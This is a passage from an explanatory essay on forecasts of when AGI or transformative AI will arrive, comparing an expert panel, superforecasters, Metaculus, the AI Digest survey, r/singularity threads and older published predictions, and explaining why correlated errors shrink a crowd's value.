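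The panel's experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The different definition could therefore account for up to about nine years of the gap, plus the time it takes for the price to fall and the panel to agree. Different groups answered the Metaculus questions, so this limit is approximate, but most of the gap looks like real disagreement about AI.

A little of it may also be due to timing. The panel answered in the spring, and Metaculus's median date became almost two years earlier between March 2026 and the second half of the year. The panel might also give an earlier date if the institute asked again.

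In the first three surveys, the institute found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This suggests that the panel's late date isn't due to its economists, even though economists have a reputation for doubting that AI will change much. The panel also isn't unusually sceptical for a group of experts. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task, including physical ones.

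AI company leaders' predictions are closer to Metaculus's forecasts. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might take five to ten years.

### As important as the Industrial Revolution

The panel also forecasts how large AI's impact will be, which is closer to the question of transformative AI. The institute uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution are level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. In spring 2026, the experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of having a level 9 impact by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as the Industrial Revolution, up from 32% in summer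 2025. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

The experts find this more likely than AGI by about the same date, partly because the 35% is an average, which a minority of very confident people can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. The forecasts are also consistent, because Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows for AI to transform society before it can do every desk job. The institute will never score the answers behind the 35% figure, unlike the panel's other forecasts, because it considers the question too subjective to resolve.

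The panel's economic forecasts are more modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for a scenario in which AI rivals or surpasses the best human workers by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. At 5%, output would double every 14 years, compared with every 35 years at the recent rate of about 2%. The median forecast is still far below the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues assumed when they looked for signs of transformative AI in bond yields.

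### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

In an early survey, the institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when offered "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as descriptions of AI progress so far. The experts' forecast was 23%. This is easy to quote as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the question didn't ask for that probability. In the "rapid" scenario, AI finishes years of research in weeks or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and writes prize-winning novels, and robots can do plumbing repairs.

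In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, one panelist might see a 10% chance of rapid progress and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%. Another panelist might see a 25% chance of rapid progress and expect shares of 84% and 2%. Both would answer 22.5%, although the second thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the first does.

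At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the scenario descriptions take up several pages. The published 23% therefore probably mixes expected vote shares with personal probabilities. A probability of 23% would also fit badly with the panel's later answers on AGI. The AI in the "rapid" scenario for 2030 would come close to passing the AGI test, yet the experts gave only about a 20% chance that AI would pass it by 2039.

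The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, saying that a future vote makes it possible to score the forecasts, and argued that the mistake had little effect on the main findings of a long report. Both points are fair, but the question was one of very few about the overall pace of AI, and many readers would have looked at it first. titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probabilities and then, separately, how they expect the panel to vote.

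A commenter on titotal's post raised another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the "slow" scenario has robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus's median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Respondents who see that much progress labelled "slow" may treat it as the minimum to expect.

### The panel's forecasts so far

Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but several forecasts already look too low.

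| Question | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 20% by 2030 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, tiers 1 to 3 | 75% by 2030 | 98% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the December 2025 survey |
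| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The Millennium Prize forecast comes from a survey in August and September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the yearly chance is constant, the first two figures imply a chance of only about 4% or 5% in the first year. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, 51 weeks after the survey closed.

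Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as massive but not without controversy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents needed 88 hours. Many more sceptical panelists had argued that such problems need new concepts, which current AI could not produce. More optimistic panelists had often cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. The optimists were right about the timing and the problem, but a different company solved it first.

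The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

The question's rules make the forecast harder to score than the news suggests. It resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, reports that somebody has found a solution. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted soon after the announcement that the institute had not accepted the proof and that OpenAI did not intend to claim the $1 million. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and took more than seven years to award its only previous one. If it has not reported a solution by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast for that date will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01, rather than the 0.81 it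 would receive for a "yes", even though AI solved the problem more than a year earlier.

Some panelists knew about the waiting period and lowered their forecasts for 2027 and 2030 because of it. The median is still good evidence that the panel underestimated AI, but weaker than if the question had been only about finding a proof.

The LiveCodeBench miss was also less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached the median forecast for 2030 almost immediately. But a commenter pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

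The fourth forecast in the table uses a measure from the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and finds how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year. Companies have released stronger models since, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is probably too low as well.

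The experts' median date for 8-hour tasks on the same measure was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The median expert expected task length to increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a factor of about 2.3, in eight months, but expected the same proportional increase from 3.4 to 8 hours to take more than three years. Progress might slow that much, but people would also produce forecasts like this if they followed the current trend for the near future and then relied on a general sense that 2030 is soon.

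These errors are all in the same direction, but the bias Lehmann found in questions that resolve early applies here too. A forecast about regulation also nearly resolved early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

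People who expected faster progress have also made mistakes. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but few people would say that happened.

Among panel members who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels on Silver's scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters now expect both AGI and 8-hour tasks slightly sooner than the experts do, although they were much more sceptical about AI in the 2022 tournament. The experts' better record on that tournament's four AI results is therefore not a reason to prefer the panel's earlier AGI date, because that date is now the superforecasters'.

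The institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the programming test and examine their other beliefs. These panelists may well expect AGI earlier, since both forecasts depend on how fast someone thinks AI is improving. Such a link would be more relevant to AGI than the tournament's comparison of accuracy with views on risk. But after a few years of fast progress, everyone who expected it would score well, including those who were merely enthusiastic.

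## Forecasts by enthusiasts: the AI Digest survey and r/singularity

Many of the earliest dates for AGI come from people who follow AI because it excites or frightens them. In the winter of 2024–25, 421 of them answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Users of r/singularity, a Reddit forum, have posted even earlier dates. The survey is more useful than the forum because respondents also made forecasts for the end of 2025, which anyone can now check. They predicted AI systems' test scores well and had mixed results on everything else.

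### The 2025 survey

AI Digest ran the survey with members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers a year later. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. About three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

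The survey used the same demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence as Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers about a year earlier, in which the median date was 2047. AI improved between the two surveys, but much of the 17-year gap probably comes from who chose to answer.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
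| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

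The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it mixed two groups whose errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30 percentage points too low, and people who answered after it were about 10 points too high. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before and 275 after. With a different split, the combined median would have been less accurate.

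Respondents started from outdated figures for Cybench and revenue, the two measures they underestimated most. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that they told respondents the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error.

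The starting figure for revenue relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have raised the correct total to about $22 billion, still leaving more than half of the miss unexplained. The three companies' revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, faster than most respondents expected.

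But they overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans worried about technology to rise about fivefold, and it rose by roughly half. People who read about AI every day can easily overestimate how much others think about it.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. But OpenAI had changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the following month that the weapons question could no longer have a clear answer. Without that question the score is 0.14, so one disputable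 ruling determines whether the forecasts did better or worse than always answering 50%.

### Why good test forecasts don't confirm 2030

The respondents were about right on benchmarks. From this, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* infers that AI seems to be roughly on track for their date of 2030, though it calls the inference naive.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it by 2030. Their average scores were 0.059 and −0.014 respectively, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so accuracy on the benchmarks is not a reason to believe the early dates over the late ones.

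People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. People can therefore disagree about how soon a high score would lead to automated AI research.

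The event also became easier to achieve in summaries of the survey. Epoch AI quotes the survey's definition as covering every task, apparently including physical ones, whereas the AI Futures Project describes it as covering every *cognitive* task. A forecast of 2030 is much bolder if it includes physical work such as plumbing than if it covers only cognitive work such as accounting.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions that resolve at the end of December. Some individual forecasts looked too low within weeks. Ajeya Cotra had come third in the 2025 survey, although she reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that even her revenue forecast was far too low. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete software tasks 24 hours long, on METR's measure, half the time.

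*I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains her reasoning. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about five hours, and that length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March she thought this was clearly too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) adds that by the summer she also doubted her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, though that case was more ambiguous than she first thought.

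Her experience seems to have been common. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than its staff expected over the previous three to five months. Manifold's play-money market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies one of the survey's questions. In March, its traders expected task length to double about every four months, or grow about eightfold in a year.

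### Dates from r/singularity

Every winter, users of r/singularity post predictions for the coming year and dates for AGI. They don't answer a fixed set of questions, and nobody scores their predictions, but the threads preserve what people said before they knew the outcome.

In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, the user ryusan8989 started a thread about what 2023 would bring. One user replied that AGI would arrive on 1 January 2023, "much to everyone's surprise", presumably as a joke. Another said AGI would come by the end of 2023 if larger models were all it took, but doubted that they were. A third expected a system to meet Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI by 2025. That date has also passed with Metaculus's question still open, though perhaps only because nobody had documented an attempt to meet the criteria.

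One user made a forecast for each year, predicting that in 2026 AGI would arrive and people would come to prefer mixed-reality headsets to smartphones. The headset prediction is plainly wrong. The user never defined AGI, so nobody can settle whether the AGI prediction is right.

The most popular reply was much more modest. It said that GPT-4 would probably be the biggest thing in AI in 2023, which was right. One user thought that 2023 would feel much like 2022 to the average person and that the big changes would come over the next two decades.

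Other communities with a strong interest in AI give later dates, so people with that interest don't always expect transformative AI in the next year or two. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a median of 2035 for AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts and 2038.5 for the singularity. (The second figure is the midpoint of 2037 and 2040, which were adjacent options in the poll.)

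### Older dates, and a bet on 2029

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 collection of 95 published predictions goes back much further. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, whatever the decade.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts predict similar dates has not held up. Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, discovered that it rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding still circulates, although they never properly compared the two groups in this collection of predictions.

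The predictions are also hard to convert into dates, because someone might write only that AI is likely by 2050 or unlikely before 2020. Armstrong and Sotala chose one year for each statement and got a median of 2030. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* instead records the earliest year by which each person thought AI more likely than not (median 2037) and the latest year at which they still thought it unlikely (median 2033). The averages differ much more, at 2040 and 2067, because a few people gave very late dates.

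All of these medians are still in the future, so more than half of the predictions have not yet failed, and the collection can't show that people who publish dates are always too early. Some early predictions, such as Good's, did fail. But published dates probably lean early even when opinion as a whole does not, because someone who expects AI in 200 years seldom writes an article saying so.

The most famous date that is still open is 2029. In 2002, Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 going to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people. This test is far harder than the five-minute chats in which judges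 usually mistook GPT-4.5 for a person.

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, when most forecasts were far later, and that date is now within about a year of Metaculus's median for general AI. If he wins, he will deserve credit for a precise forecast that he never changed. But dozens of people have named dates, and some would be close even if all of them had guessed. Unlike the forum posts, the bet has rules for deciding which man was wrong.

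### What 1,900 opinions are worth

About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus's general AI question, but adding forecasters doesn't cancel the mistakes they share. A short formula shows how much this matters.

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have an average correlation of c. A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The average of n forecasts then has an error with variance

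σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n).

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. If m people had unrelated errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the crowd is worth:

m = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/n).

| Average correlation | 10 forecasters | 421 forecasters | 1,900 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 421 | 1,900 |
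| 0.01 | 9.2 | 81 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the Metaculus crowd is worth about 3.3 independent forecasters, and so is the AI Digest survey with less than a quarter as many people. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be almost invisible in a comparison of two people, reduces 1,900 forecasters to 95. (The formula is for an average, but a median behaves in much the same way.)

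Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors are for AGI dates, because the errors can't be measured yet. For shorter forecasts, the AI Digest survey shows that the correlation is well above zero. Some respondents gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% of the 111 ranges for revenue. If those 111 people had been well calibrated and their errors unrelated, a share below 70% would have occurred less than 1% of the time.

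When errors are correlated, who the extra forecasters are matters much more than how many there are. If the correlation is 0.3 and Metaculus attracts another 1,900 people like the ones it has, the crowd is still worth 3.3 independent forecasters. Averaging the crowd's date with that of ten outsiders, whose errors are correlated with each other's but not with the crowd's, would raise that to about six. This is a good reason to survey economists and superforecasters as well as people who read AI newsletters, even if the newsletter readers know more about AI.

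### How mistakes come to be shared

Self-selection is probably the largest source of shared error in the AI Digest survey. Suppose 1,000 people know enough to have a view, and half of them expect AGI before 2040. If 40% of that half answer a survey about AI but only 10% of the other half do, then 80% of respondents will expect AGI before 2040, even though nobody has copied anyone or reasoned badly. Surveying ten times as many people through the same newsletter would give the same result.

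People who follow AI also read the same things. AI Digest showed every respondent the same outdated Cybench and revenue figures, and shared arguments can affect forecasts in the same way. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that the *AI 2027* scenario predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, and that the survey's respondents also overestimated scores on that benchmark. The scenario's writers and the respondents belong to much the same circles. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff took part in the survey under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st, so the shared outlook evidently didn't make them bad forecasters. But the scenario and the survey reflect much the same opinion, so they don't count as two separate reasons to expect rapid progress.

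A visible median can also pull forecasts together. Metaculus shows its users the community prediction, and a newcomer without strong views may sensibly start from it. The five invented forecasters Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva had 50% dates of 2030, 2033, 2036, 2040 and 2070. If each of them sees the median of 2036 and moves halfway towards it, the median doesn't change, but the gap between Ben and Dev shrinks from seven years to three and a half. The crowd now looks more certain, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Each forecaster may have been right to give the others some weight, but a reader would be wrong to treat the new agreement as five people reaching similar conclusions separately.

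Commentators then repeat the crowd's date, and readers can mistake it for a new forecast. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns about the risks of AI, remarked that the time left to weak AGI had "plummeted" on Metaculus. *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, lists his remark under November 2026. A reader could easily take this for Tegmark's own estimate and count it separately from the Metaculus median he was citing. If a Metaculus user then brings their forecast forward because eminent scientists expect AGI soon, the crowd's new forecast is partly based on its earlier one.

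The r/singularity thread shows how closely these groups overlap. The user who expected weakly general AI by 2025 took the definition from Metaculus and also forecast there. The thread's creator hoped that Sam Altman was right about AGI coming sooner than people think. Another user had until recently considered 2045 a plausible date for AGI, which is also Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Because the Reddit users had been reading Metaculus and Altman, a journalist who found similar dates on Reddit, on Metaculus and in an interview with Altman might mistake them for three independent forecasts.

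### When the sceptics were further off

Epoch AI points out that the survey's respondents were probably more optimistic about rapid progress than almost anyone else in the world, yet they still underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half. Their forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were also too low, so the evidence above doesn't show that enthusiasts expect too much of AI. People with a more cautious reputation have often done worse. Superforecasters, for example, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

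Individual enthusiasts have forecast less accurately than the survey's median. *2025 in AI predictions* grades public forecasts about that year, and most of them predicted more progress than occurred. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, meaning a program that could prove theorems in proof-checking software as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. But bold predictions are overrepresented in such lists, which makes enthusiasts look less accurate than they are.

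The verdict on McLau's forecast also depends heavily on the question. He did far worse on the 2025 deadline than anyone who had said 5%. But OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems less than nine months after that deadline, much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had expected. Someone who had concluded from McLau's forecast only that a proof was close would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who relied on the panel.

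A reader can reasonably give an enthusiast's date little weight without treating it as evidence against an early arrival. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2032 and then learns that r/singularity expects it by then. If the forum would predict this whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 30%. If the forum is slightly more likely to predict it when it is true, say 95% of the time rather than 85%, the reader should raise the estimate to about 32%. The reader should lower the estimate only if the forum is more likely to predict AGI by 2032 when AGI isn't coming by then, and it is hard to see why that would be so.

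People often push their own forecast later when they hear an early one from someone they find overexcited. They may be right to ignore that forecast, but the person's enthusiasm doesn't change the evidence from test scores and revenue.

A change in an enthusiast's forecast can be more informative than the forecast itself. Someone who has said "three years away" for a decade adds no information by repeating it, but if they move to ten years after a disappointing set of models, something probably overcame their usual optimism. A long-standing sceptic's move to an earlier date is informative for the same reason.
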